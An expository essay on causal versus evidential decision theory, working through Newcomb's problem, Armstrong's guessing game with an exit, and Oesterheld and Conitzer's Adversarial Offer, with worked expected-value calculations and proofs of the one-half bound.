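# Causal decision theory against a predictor of one's choices: why the agent never declines to play, and which reasoning does

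## Newcomb's problem and two ways to value a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The usual advice is to weight the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two leading versions of this advice. An agent that follows CDT considers only what an act would cause, while one that follows EDT also considers what the act is evidence of. The two theories usually recommend the same choice in ordinary life, but they disagree when someone has predicted the agent's choice and set the payoffs according to that prediction.

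Philosophers and computer scientists have used such predictors to design a game in which CDT does badly. The player either makes one of several plays or takes the exit, declining to play in return for a fixed payoff. A predictor has already guessed which play she would make and has arranged for that play to lose. A player who follows CDT must think that at least one play has a good chance of winning, so she plays, and if the predictor is good she loses on average. The game is based on an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which has no exit and in which nobody loses money.

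### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought up the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In 1974, Gardner gave Nozick most of the *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, in which Nozick restated the puzzle and answered readers' letters.

A player faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the second. Before she chooses, a predictor guesses what she will do and sets the contents of the second box. It puts in $1 million if it guesses that she will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it guesses that she will take both. She knows all of this, and she knows that the predictor has usually been right about other people in her position.

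| | Predictor guessed one box | Predictor guessed two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick attached no number to the predictor's skill, saying only that the player has "enormous confidence" in it. Any calculation needs a number, so Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes R for the probability that the predictor guesses right, which is the same for people who take one box as for people who take two. R must also be the player's own credence (her degree of belief, written as a probability) that the predictor has guessed right, whichever choice she makes and given everything else she knows. One of Neal's players is a philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can work out that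 the second box is empty before she decides, so for her, despite the predictor's good record, taking one box is no longer evidence that the million is there. A stated accuracy of 0.75 is therefore a claim about the player's credences as well as the predictor's past results.

### Expected utility, with two kinds of weight

Utility measures how much an agent wants an outcome, and here it is measured in dollars. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its outcomes across the states the world might be in, weighted by the probability of each state. A free ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected utility of 5.

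The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He has treated his chance of passing as fixed when studying would raise it. The probability used to weight each state must therefore depend on the act, and the two theories differ over how.

EDT uses conditional probabilities. For an act A and states S:

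V(A) = sum over S of P(S | A) × u(A, S)

P(S | A) is the probability of S and A together, divided by the probability of A. An agent who conditions on an act revises all their credences as if they had just learned that they will do it, including credences about the act's causes and about predictions already made.

CDT uses unconditional credences for any state that the act does not cause:

U(A) = sum over S of P(S) × u(A, S)

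When the act affects the state, as studying affects passing, the weight is the probability that the state would come about if the agent did the act. Studying has the higher value under both formulas. The formulas differ when an act is evidence for a state without influencing it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss doesn't influence the second.

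Causal decision theorists have written their formula in several ways. Some weight outcomes by the probability of statements such as "if I took one box, the million would be there". Others weight them by the probability of complete hypotheses about what depends on what. According to the encyclopedia, the versions agree whenever their background assumptions hold. In Newcomb's problem, they all favour taking both boxes.

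### Conditioning and intervening

If a guess made yesterday matches a choice made today and neither causes the other, the natural explanation is a common cause. Something about the player, which may include how she reasons about puzzles like this one, leads to her choice and also leaves traces that the predictor reads.

```
   Conditioning on the act          Intervening on the act

          character                        character
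          /       \                        /
         v         v                      v
   prediction     act               prediction     act <-- fixed from
          \       /                        \       /         outside
           v     v                          v     v
            payoff                           payoff
```

The arrows point only from cause to effect, but learning about an effect can also give us evidence about its cause. Suppose the player learns that she is going to take one box. This is evidence that she has the character of a one-boxer. The predictor examined that character, so she should also become more confident that it predicted one box and that the million is therefore there. In the left-hand diagram, this inference goes from the act up to the common cause, then down to the prediction.

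To intervene on an act is to suppose that something outside the system fixes it. The arrow from character to act disappears, and with it the route by which the act carried news about the past. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls this "arrow-breaking". Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, does the same thing with equations. Each variable in his model has an equation that computes it from its causes. An intervention deletes the equation for the act and puts a constant wherever the act appears in the others. The prediction does not lie downstream of the act, so its probability stays where it was. (A predictor that simulates the player complicates this picture, since she may then be the simulation.)

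The probability of an outcome under an intervention is usually written P(outcome | do(act)). Some people call the operation "causal conditioning", which in this debate means intervention. Stern points out that the do-expression is a different kind of supposition from the one in a conditional probability, although both use a vertical bar. An agent who "causally conditions" on taking one box learns nothing about what is in it.

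### The numbers

Let the predictor be right 75 percent of the time. Under EDT the two options come to:

One box: 0.75 × 1,000,000 + 0.25 × 0 = 750,000

Two boxes: 0.25 × 1,001,000 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 251,000

Taking one box wins by almost half a million dollars. For CDT, write q for the player's unconditional credence that the million is in the second box:

One box: q × 1,000,000

Two boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

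Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one for every value of q, so the player can choose without knowing q. Its value depends on which choice she expects to make. It is 0.25 if she is certain that she will take both boxes and 0.75 if she is certain that she will take one.

| | EDT | CDT, sure of taking two boxes | CDT, sure of taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one box | $750,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
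| Value of two boxes | $251,000 | $251,000 | $751,000 |

A player who is sure that she will take both boxes expects $251,000 on either theory. The theories disagree about how she should value the alternative, taking only the second box. Its value is $750,000 if she conditions on that choice, but $250,000 if she intervenes, because leaving the first box would not have changed the one-in-four chance that the second contains a million dollars.

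How good does the predictor have to be before an EDT agent takes one box? The two values are equal when

R × 1,000,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which gives 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, or R = 0.5005. A predictor a shade better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold depends on the sizes of the prizes, and if the large one were only ten times the small one it would rise to 0.55. Many of the people who wrote to Gardner's column found the 0.5005 figure for themselves and saw no further problem. Nozick thought that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal, who also favours two boxes, thinks Nozick was wrong about people and that many would still take one. Whoever is right about that, anyone who switches to one box only when the predictor is nearly infallible has some reason for switching that is not in the EDT formula, since the formula favoured one box long before.

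### Dominance

Because q dropped out of the CDT comparison, the argument can be made more simply, without probabilities. If the million is in the box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both boxes therefore dominates taking one, meaning that it does better in every state.

The student who would not study also had a dominance argument, and it was a bad one, so the principle needs a restriction. Whether an option dominates also depends on how one divides up the states. Nozick observed that if the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", neither option dominates, because taking one box pays more in the first state and taking two pays more in the second. One possible restriction is to allow dominance reasoning only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. That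 would rule it out in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box are strongly correlated with the choice.

Nozick had set out this restriction in his original essay and then rejected it because of examples like this one. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because an academic career would be a sign that his father was the one with the gene. The son's career is evidence about his parentage but has no influence on it. On Nozick's account, dominance reasoning is sound when the acts do not influence the states, regardless of the probabilities. It is therefore sound in Newcomb's problem, where the choice does not influence the contents of the second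 box.

He cautioned that a clear case does not settle an unclear one merely by resembling it, since whatever makes the second case unclear might also be a reason to decide it differently. David Lewis, who worked out one of the standard versions of CDT, was less hesitant and thought that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which the agent acts so as to receive good news about things outside her control. The smoking lesion, the best-known example of this kind, is still the main example used against EDT.

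### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers can defend their choice without a theory of causation by pointing out that they end up with more money. Lewis concedes this in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), whose title is the one-boxers' taunt. One-boxers also concede the facts on the other side. In *Riches and Rationality*, which presents the dispute as a conversation between two players, the one-boxer agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, whatever the prediction was, but she still thinks she chose well.

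Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, "there were no millions to be had". If 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a predictor with accuracy 0.75, then 750 of the one-boxers find a full box and 250 an empty one, while 250 of the two-boxers find a full box and 750 an empty one. On average the one-boxers leave with $750,000 and the two-boxers with $251,000. But two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers whose box had the same contents, whether full or empty. The two-boxers are poorer overall because the predictor foresaw their choice and gave them worse options. Lewis, following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, concludes that a good enough predictor can reward irrational people richly, so the one-boxers' greater wealth does not show that they chose rationally.

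A version with both boxes transparent somewhat supports this reply. People who would leave a visible $1,000 behind would still tend to find a million beside it. But according to Neal, advocates of both theories widely hold that a player who can see what is in the boxes should take both. An EDT advocate who agrees cannot also say that the rational choice is always the one made by the people who end up richest. The example has a flaw, since a player who resolves to take only the second box if it is empty and both if it is full will always prove the predictor wrong.

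One-boxers still defend their view. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that a player who has already decided to take both boxes has no intelligible aim left that could justify the decision. The only candidate is "getting more than I would if I were to one-box", which the paper does not accept as an aim. A causal decision theorist will reply that choosing just is comparing an option with what the alternatives would have brought. It is hard to see how either side could then persuade the other.

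Lewis came to much the same view of the taunt itself, with regret. He wanted both camps to agree that a predictor can make the rational choice the less profitable one, whichever theory of rationality is true. So he tried to construct a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor leaves a million only for players it expects to go against EDT. No such predictor is possible. Once it has convinced a player that some choice attracts the million, the million is likely conditional on that choice, so EDT ranks it first. A one-boxer therefore can never be sure, at the moment of choosing, that the option she rejects as irrational is the one that is richly rewarded. Lewis called the result a "standoff", because she can consistently keep treating wealth as a test of rationality and a two-boxer can consistently reject that test.

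Some of the disagreement is about what the money is supposed to measure. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can decide which theory a whole population follows. If the predictor picks up on the theory that people follow, switching them from CDT to EDT changes the predictions as well as the choices. With Newcomb's payoffs CDT then does better only if the switch shifts the probability of a two-box prediction by less than 0.001. A CDT advocate can accept all of this. She can agree, as the encyclopedia explains, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor has looked, and still hold that once the boxes are filled the rational act is to take both. (Functional decision theory, a newer rival, has the agent choose as if she were settling what her way of reasoning yields wherever it is run or modelled, the predictor's model included.)

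Opinion has stayed divided over whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 readers who sent a solution to Gardner's column, 89 favored one box and 37 favored both. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent preferred two boxes and 31 percent preferred one.

A two-boxer can accept that. She gains at least $1,000, pays nothing, and never turns down an option that would have paid her more. Her critics can say only that other people, who were offered better boxes, did better. A stronger objection requires a game that players must pay to enter, in which she can see beforehand that players like her lose money on average, and in which she could keep her money by declining to play.

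## A guessing game with an exit: the one-half bound

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a game of this kind. The player can say "zero", say "one", or leave. A predictor has already guessed which she will do. If she says the word the predictor guessed, she loses 1, and if she says the other word, she wins 3. If she leaves, she neither wins nor loses anything. In Armstrong's version, a player who loses has to choose again, which raises the question of whether she could learn from a run of losses. But a single round is enough to show why an agent that follows CDT plays at all.

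Suppose first that the predictor only ever guesses "zero" or "one".

| | Predictor guessed "zero" | Predictor guessed "one" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "zero" | −1 | 3 |
| Say "one" | 3 | −1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

Dominance settles Newcomb's problem for a two-boxer but not this game, because each play beats leaving in one column and does worse in the other. The player therefore has to consider how likely each column is.

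### The proof

Write p for her unconditional credence that the predictor guessed "zero", so that 1 − p is her credence that it guessed "one". Nothing she says can change a guess already made, so CDT uses the same two weights for both plays:

Say "zero": (1 − p) × 3 − p × 1 = 3 − 4p

Say "one": p × 3 − (1 − p) × 1 = 4p − 1

Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, they cannot both be less than one half. If p is at least one half, "one" has at least an even chance of winning. If p is less than one half, "zero" has a better than even chance. Either way, some play wins with a probability of at least one half, and that play is worth at least

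0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

Leaving is worth 0, so CDT recommends playing. This is the one-half bound. The formulas confirm it, since 3 − 4p and 4p − 1 add up to 2 for every p, so the larger is at least 1. It equals 1 only when p is one half. For example, a player who is 90 percent confident that the predictor guessed "zero" values saying "one" at 2.6.

For EDT, let R again be the predictor's accuracy, here the probability that the guess matches her word, whichever word she says. Both plays then have the same value:

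(1 − R) × 3 − R × 1 = 3 − 4R

This is negative whenever R is above 0.75. At an accuracy of 0.9, each play is worth −0.6, so EDT recommends leaving. If 1,000 people play against that predictor, about 900 lose 1 and about 100 win 3, so together they lose about 600.

| Accuracy | Value of either play under EDT | Least possible value of the better play under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
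| 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

The last column never changes because R does not occur anywhere in the proof.

The threshold of 0.75 comes from Armstrong's stakes. With a prize of w and a loss of l, the better play is worth at least (w − l)/2 under CDT, which is positive whenever the prize is larger than the loss. Under EDT both plays have a negative value once R exceeds w/(w + l), and that fraction is close to one half when the prize is only slightly larger than the loss. If the prize is 1.2, the loss is 1 and the predictor is right 60 percent of the time, CDT still values some play at 0.1 or more, while people who play lose 0.12 on average. The predictor therefore only has to do better than a coin toss, provided the stakes are set to suit its accuracy.

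### When the predictor may have expected her to leave

The player can leave, and a good predictor should sometimes predict that she will. This third possible guess makes playing more attractive to a CDT agent, because Armstrong's rule pays the player for any mismatch. If the predictor guessed that she would leave, "zero" and "one" both win.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) cover this possibility in their proof of the bound in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They wrote the proof for a game in which a seller puts money in the boxes she predicts a buyer will not take, but it carries over directly to the guessing game. P(zero), P(one) and P(leave) denote the player's credences about what the predictor guessed.

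1. The three credences add up to 1.
2. Saying "zero" wins unless the predictor guessed "zero", so its chance of winning is P(one) + P(leave). Likewise, the chance for "one" is P(zero) + P(leave).
3. Added together, these two chances come to P(zero) + P(one) + 2 × P(leave), which equals 1 + P(leave).
4. No credence is negative, so the total is at least 1, and at least one of the two chances is at least one half.

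The third step gives more than one half whenever P(leave) is above zero. At Armstrong's stakes, the better play is worth at least 1 + 2 × P(leave), which is 2 if the player is 50 percent confident that the predictor expected her to leave and 3 if she is certain of it. So a CDT agent who has firmly decided to leave, and thinks a good predictor foresaw this, has more reason to play than when she was undecided.

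### More than two plays

Now suppose the player chooses among n words, and the predictor can make only one of them lose. Her credences that each word is the losing one add up to at most 1, so she must give at least one word a probability of at least 1 − 1/n of winning. With ten words, a player who follows CDT can therefore always find one that she thinks has at least a 90 percent chance of winning, which gives it an expected value of at least 2.6 at Armstrong's stakes. But if the predictor still guesses her word with an accuracy of 0.9, she loses 0.6 on average.

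The stronger guarantee means a CDT agent will accept much worse stakes. Suppose there are ten words, the prize is 1 and the loss is 8. Under CDT, the best word is worth at least 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, so the agent plays. Against a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9, players lose an average of 7.1 per game. They lose an average of 0.8 per game even against a predictor that is right one time in five, only twice the rate of blind guessing.

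If a single guess can make k of the n words lose, the same argument shows that some word wins with probability at least 1 − k/n. When k equals n, this bound is zero and the argument fails.

### The general condition

CDT rejects the exit for the same reason in each of these games, though the numbers vary. Suppose the player picks "zero" or "one" by tossing a fair coin. If the predictor guessed "zero", the coin yields −1 half the time and 3 half the time, an average of 1. The average is also 1 if the predictor guessed "one", and it is 3 if the predictor guessed that the player would leave. This mixture of plays beats leaving whatever the predictor guessed, so it beats leaving under any credences about the guess. The mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the two plays, so at least one of them is worth at least as much as the mixture and also beats leaving.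 The coin is used only in the proof, and the player doesn't have to toss one.

Conversely, if no single mixture of plays beats the exit in every state, the exit is best under some credences. This follows from a lemma in David Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), which shows that a strategy is a best response to some belief about the opponent's choice if and only if no mixed strategy strictly dominates it. In the games the lemma covers, a player's belief about her opponent's move stays the same whichever of her own moves she is evaluating. The lemma applies here because CDT treats the predictor's guess in the same way.

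*Justifiability and Dominance*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Pierpaolo Battigalli (2026), contains an example very close to Armstrong's game. One action pays 4 or 1 depending on the opponent's move, another pays 1 or 4, and a third pays 2 in either case. Subtracting 2 from every payoff gives a guessing game with a prize of 2, a loss of 1 and an exit worth 0. The third action is never a best response, because an even mixture of the first two pays 2.5 on average whatever the opponent does.

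The converse is harder to prove. If no mixture beats the exit in every state, an opponent who sees the player's mixture before picking the state can always keep her from doing better than the exit. A theorem of John von Neumann's implies that the opponent can do equally well by going first, as long as he can choose probabilities for the states instead of a single state. So there must be a single set of probabilities under which no mixture, and hence no play, is worth more than the exit. If those are the player's credences, CDT permits her to leave. Battigalli traces the idea to Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1940s, which predates Pearce's discovery of the result.

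Pearce's lemma covers games with finitely many strategies. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* (Zimper 2005) extends it to compact sets of strategies, such as the points on a dial. So a predictor can exploit a player who points anywhere on a dial, just as it can exploit one who picks a word, if the payoffs vary continuously with the point guessed and some mixture of points beats the exit whatever point the predictor guessed.

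### Where the bound does not force her to play

The condition fails if the exit pays more than any mixture of plays can guarantee. In Armstrong's game that guarantee is 1. Suppose leaving pays 1.5 and the predictor guesses only "zero" or "one". A player whose p is between 0.375 and 0.625 values both plays at less than 1.5, so she leaves. Outside that range she still plays. If the predictor can also guess that she will leave, a player who has settled on leaving will change her mind if the exit pays only 1.5. Once she is 90 percent confident that the predictor foresaw her leaving, CDT values the better play at 2.8 or more, so leaving remains her best option only if the exit pays at least that much.

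The condition also fails if some guess makes every play lose. For example, Armstrong's rule could be changed so that a player who speaks after the predictor guessed "leave" loses 1. No mixture of plays then beats leaving when the guess was "leave". A player who is 90 percent confident that the predictor guessed "leave" gives each word at most a 10 percent chance of winning, values it at −0.6 or less, and leaves. But a player who is 90 percent confident that the guess was "zero" still values "one" at 2.6. So a CDT agent can leave under the new rule, but won't always do so. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a similar variant in which the seller leaves every box empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. A buyer who follows CDT can then decline if she suspects that the seller expected a coin toss.

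The proof also assumes that the player has a single credence for each state and ranks options by their expected utility. Someone could give up one of these assumptions and keep much of CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an agent who has a range of credences and judges each option by the credence that is worst for it. Suppose her range includes p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. Each of these makes a different word a good bet, but saying "zero" is worth −0.6 if p is 0.9, and saying "one" is worth −0.6 if p is 0.1, so she leaves. The same agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because that pays $1,000 more in every state. This approach may suit a causalist who cares more about dominance than about expected utility, though it means giving up precise credences.

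A player may also be averse to risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses a theory of Lara Buchak's that values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting it. If the function squares probabilities, as in Solomon's worked example, a word with an even chance of winning is worth −1 + 4 × 0.25 = 0, the same as leaving. If it cubes them, the word is worth −0.5 and the player leaves. But risk aversion makes her leave only while she thinks the two words about equally likely to win. At p = 0.9 the player who cubes probabilities values "one" at about 1.9 and plays. She would also turn down a game against a "predictor" that guessed by tossing a coin, although that game pays 1 on average, so the predictor's accuracy is not her reason for leaving.

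### What the formula leaves out

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, presents the same game with the −1 and the 3 in two boxes, and attributes a CDT agent's willingness to play to a "causal delusion" that its expected value is positive. Yet the player need not have any false beliefs. Let her be certain that she will speak and that the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, and write s for her credence that she will say "zero". Her credence that the predictor guessed "zero" is then

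p = 0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8 × s

If she has no idea which word she will say, s and p are both one half and CDT values each word at 1. If she is sure that she will say "zero", p is 0.9, and CDT values "zero" at −0.6 and "one" at 2.6. In both cases, she should expect to win −0.6, as an EDT agent would, because she knows how good the predictor is and how players like her do.

Her belief about the predictor's accuracy affects p only through what she already expects to do. CDT does not use that belief again when she considers a particular word, because the accuracy is a fact about P(S | A), the probability of a guess given the act, and CDT's formula has only P(S), the probability of a guess already made. CDT omits P(S | A) deliberately, and in a passage that Neal quotes, Lewis calls it "essential" to use unconditional credences here. In the guessing game, she therefore values "one"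 at 2.6 using a credence that she would abandon as soon as she decided to say "one".

The critics say this is her mistake. She should evaluate each word using what she would believe about the guess if she were going to say it. She knows in advance that whatever reasoning leads her to "one" has probably led the predictor there too.

A causal decision theorist can reply that leaving is also strange, because a player who leaves has always passed up a better option. Whatever the predictor guessed, some word would have won 3. Solomon, discussing a similar game, adds that the argument for playing safe regardless of one's attitude to risk relies on conditional probabilities, which causal decision theorists have already refused to use. The two sides still disagree on that point, as they did over Newcomb's problem.

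The critic can agree that a winning word exists and still doubt that the player can find it, since nine times out of ten the predictor has guessed whichever word she settles on. Lewis's reply that two-boxers never had a million to take is also harder to use here, because the players who lose 1 in Armstrong's game could have left with 0, and the predictor had no power to take that option away.

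## Two boxes for sale: the Adversarial Offer

In the Adversarial Offer, Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the guessing game into a sale, so that the predictor gains whatever the player loses. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she thought he would not buy, so she filled both if she expected him to buy nothing. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he has no random device whose result she could not foresee.

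His net payoffs, in dollars, are:

| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy box 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is Armstrong's game with a prize of 2 instead of 3, so by the one-half bound the buyer must give some box at least an even chance of holding $3. That box costs $1 and has an expected value of at least $1.50, for an expected gain of at least $0.50. A buyer who follows CDT therefore buys a box.

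The box the buyer chooses contains money only if the seller's prediction was wrong, which happens one time in four. The seller therefore collects $1 per sale, pays out $0.75 on average and expects to gain $0.25. She also keeps any money in the unsold boxes. An EDT buyer makes the same calculation, values each box at −$0.25 and buys nothing. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, several newer theories that favour one box in Newcomb's problem also recommend declining.

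The kind of mistake the seller makes affects how attractive the offer looks to a CDT buyer, but not her expected gain. Suppose he is sure that he will buy box 1. If she errs only by predicting that he will buy box 2, he values that box at $1.25. If she errs only by predicting that he will buy nothing, box 2 is certain to be full and he values it at $2.

### A loss the buyer could have refused

A two-boxer never loses money in Newcomb's problem, and he wouldn't overpay to play it. If the predictor is nearly infallible, he expects the second box to be empty, so he would pay only about $1,000, which is what the game is worth to him. In the Adversarial Offer, he pays $1 for a box that yields buyers like him $0.75 on average, even though he could decline and keep his dollar.

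Oesterheld and Conitzer think that a voluntary loss of this kind is a more serious objection to a decision theory than missing out on a million. No theory can make its followers the richest people in every situation, because a benefactor could always pay only those who follow a rival theory, however well everyone else reasons. But such a benefactor only withholds money, and people who were free to decline lose nothing by dealing with him.

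Newcomb's predictor gives away large sums for no obvious reason, so a causal decision theorist can regard the cost of two-boxing as negligible because he will never meet such a predictor. The seller in the Adversarial Offer, by contrast, makes a profit, so if she can predict people who follow CDT, she has a reason to look for them, whichever theory she follows herself.

The buyer's loss does not depend on the seller having inside knowledge, a common reason people lose in trades. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this with a version in which a third party makes the prediction, fills the boxes and gives them to the seller closed. She never looks inside, so she knows no more about the contents than the buyer does, but she still gains $0.25 per sale.

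The buyer and the seller agree from the start that if he buys box 1, it is empty with a probability of 0.75. He doesn't use this conditional probability when he decides by CDT, but once he has paid, he knows that he bought box 1 and has to revise his credences. He may have valued the box at $1.50 or more before buying it, but now he values it at $0.75, as the seller does, and would sell it back to her for 80 cents. All he has learned since is what he did, and he could have foreseen that he would change his mind.

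Neal points out that all three options, including declining, bring immediate regret. The buyer's regret therefore doesn't prove that he chose badly, although declining would have let him keep his dollar.

### How little accuracy the seller needs

As in the guessing game, the seller only has to do better than a coin toss, provided she sets the prize to suit her accuracy. Suppose she is right with a probability of 1/2 + ε, where ε is her edge, and puts m dollars instead of $3 in each box that she expects him to leave. CDT then values the better box at

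m/2 − 1 or more,

which is positive whenever m is above 2. The seller's expected gain from a sale is

1 − (1/2 − ε) × m,

which is positive whenever m is below 2/(1 − 2ε). Any prize between those two amounts will tempt the buyer and still make money for the seller. Her gain is largest when the prize is barely above $2, where it comes close to 2ε dollars.

| Seller's accuracy | Prizes that work | Upper limit on her gain per sale |
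|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $2 to $2.04 | $0.02 |
| 0.55 | $2 to $2.22 | $0.10 |
| 0.6 | $2 to $2.50 | $0.20 |
| 0.75 | $2 to $4 | $0.50 |
| 0.9 | $2 to $10 | $0.80 |

With an accuracy of 0.55, for example, she could offer $2.10. The buyer would expect a net gain of at least 5 cents from the better box, but the seller would gain 5.5 cents on average.

An edge of this size is realistic. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. Suppose a player may decline or play one round, in which she receives $1.25 if she wins, pays $1 if she loses, and gets nothing for a tie. Against any throw by her opponent, one of her three throws wins, one loses, and one ties, so their expected values add up to $1.25 − $1 = $0.25 whatever she believes about the opponent. The best throw must be worth at least a third of that, about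 8 cents, so she should play according to CDT.

Suppose her opponent is one of the programs that play the game online. By October 2020, one of them had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost. If a third of the rounds are ties and she does no better than the program's other opponents, she loses about 9 cents a round. Those opponents were presumably playing for fun and might have been harder to predict with money at stake. The program also has earlier rounds to learn from, which the seller of the boxes may not have. Still, most of us know someone who beats us at a guessing game slightly more often than we beat them, and we wouldn't bet against that person merely because the bet paid slightly better than even odds.

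### Could anyone predict such a buyer?

The best defence of CDT would be to show that its followers can never be in this position. The seller only has to predict the buyer better than chance, so the defence has to show that a buyer who follows CDT is completely unpredictable, which most people aren't. A defender could answer that a somewhat predictable person isn't properly following CDT, which includes outthinking the seller or acting at random.

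Oesterheld and Conitzer object that some agents can't be unpredictable. Let the buyer be a deterministic computer program, and let the seller have a copy of its code. She can run the copy and see which box it buys. The defender would have to conclude that no such program could follow CDT. Yet the program could assign probabilities to the contents of the boxes and buy the one with the higher expected value, and the theory seems to ask for nothing more. In principle someone could also predict any physical agent that chooses deterministically, by copying it atom by atom. (A coin would make the buyer less predictable if he used it, but CDT never ranks tossing a coin above simply buying the better box.)

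Neal has a newer argument for impossibility that doesn't depend on doubts about prediction in general. He thinks a predictor could get choices in Newcomb's problem right fairly often by sorting people into categories whose members tend to choose differently. His doubts concern cases in which CDT's recommendation keeps changing as the player makes up her mind. He works through one such case, Newcomb insurance, which comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The player chooses one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Two of the combinations matter for CDT. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong always pays $75. Taking two boxes and making the same bet pays $175 if the predictor expected her to take one box, and loses $25 if it expected two. The second combination is better only if she thinks a one-box prediction is more likely than not. But as she leans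 towards one box, she comes to think that prediction more likely, which makes taking two boxes look better. Leaning towards two boxes has the opposite effect.

Neal asks how such a person would decide. He imagines a screen that shows her current choice, a button that switches it, and a clock that will stop at a moment she can't anticipate. Each time she leans one way, her credences shift and she soon has a reason to press the button. She keeps switching, so her final choice depends on when the clock stops, and an uncomfortable chair or a thought about dinner could change it. Neal concludes that predicting her choice with even 80 percent accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the whole person, which is far beyond present technology. He thinks that forbidding randomising in such a problem amounts to forbidding the use of CDT, so the problem can't test the theory. He leaves open whether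 the argument also covers the Adversarial Offer.

Much of the argument seems to carry over. A buyer who leans towards box 1 thinks that box 1 is probably empty and switches to box 2, then switches back for the same reason. If his time runs out at an unpredictable moment, the seller is right about half the time and the buyer makes 50 cents on average. But this helps only a buyer who keeps reconsidering. CDT's formula ranks the options using the credences he has when he chooses, and it doesn't require him to start again every time he changes his mind. Someone who calculates the values once and buys the better box has followed it, and a seller who knows his habits may well predict his choice. The argument also doesn't cover a computer program, since the seller can rerun its deliberations, including the switches.

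The seller also needs much less than 80 percent accuracy. Suppose half of all buyers end up with the left-hand box 55 percent of the time, however much they switch, and the other half end up with the right-hand box, also 55 percent of the time. None of them has noticed this bias, but the seller can tell the two groups apart. Her accuracy is then 55 percent, and she makes a profit with a prize of $2.10. To rule out such a seller, Neal would have to show that switching removes even a bias this small.

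If the seller predicts by running a copy of the buyer, a causal decision theorist has another way to avoid buying at an expected loss. The buyer may be unable to tell whether he is the copy, and if he is, his choice causes the seller to leave one of the boxes empty. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study when such doubt would lead a CDT agent to follow the plan it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. They warn that the version of CDT they use works badly when the agent can't randomise, and in the original Adversarial Offer the buyer can't.

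### Is the offer a fair test?

A causal decision theorist might admit that such sellers could exist but deny that decision theory is meant to deal with them. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this objection to complaining that a car was tested underwater. They don't expect many decision theorists to make it, because the case resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. It would be strange to praise CDT for how it handles a predictor who gives money away, then excuse it from handling one who charges. And if CDT doesn't apply to predictable agents, such as the artificial agents Oesterheld and Conitzer mention, whose behaviour is fixed by a program, those agents still need some theory.

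The complaint is more plausible if it covers only cases that could never happen. Neal holds that a viable theory has to give the right advice in problems that could actually arise, with no fantastic elements. A bet on rock-paper-scissors against a slightly better guesser appears to be such a problem. Anyone who accepts Neal's standard but wants to dismiss the bet would therefore have to show that a person who really followed CDT could never be at a disadvantage in it. This is the impossibility claim again, and defending it requires answering the objections about small biases and buyers who decide only once.

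### Accepting the loss

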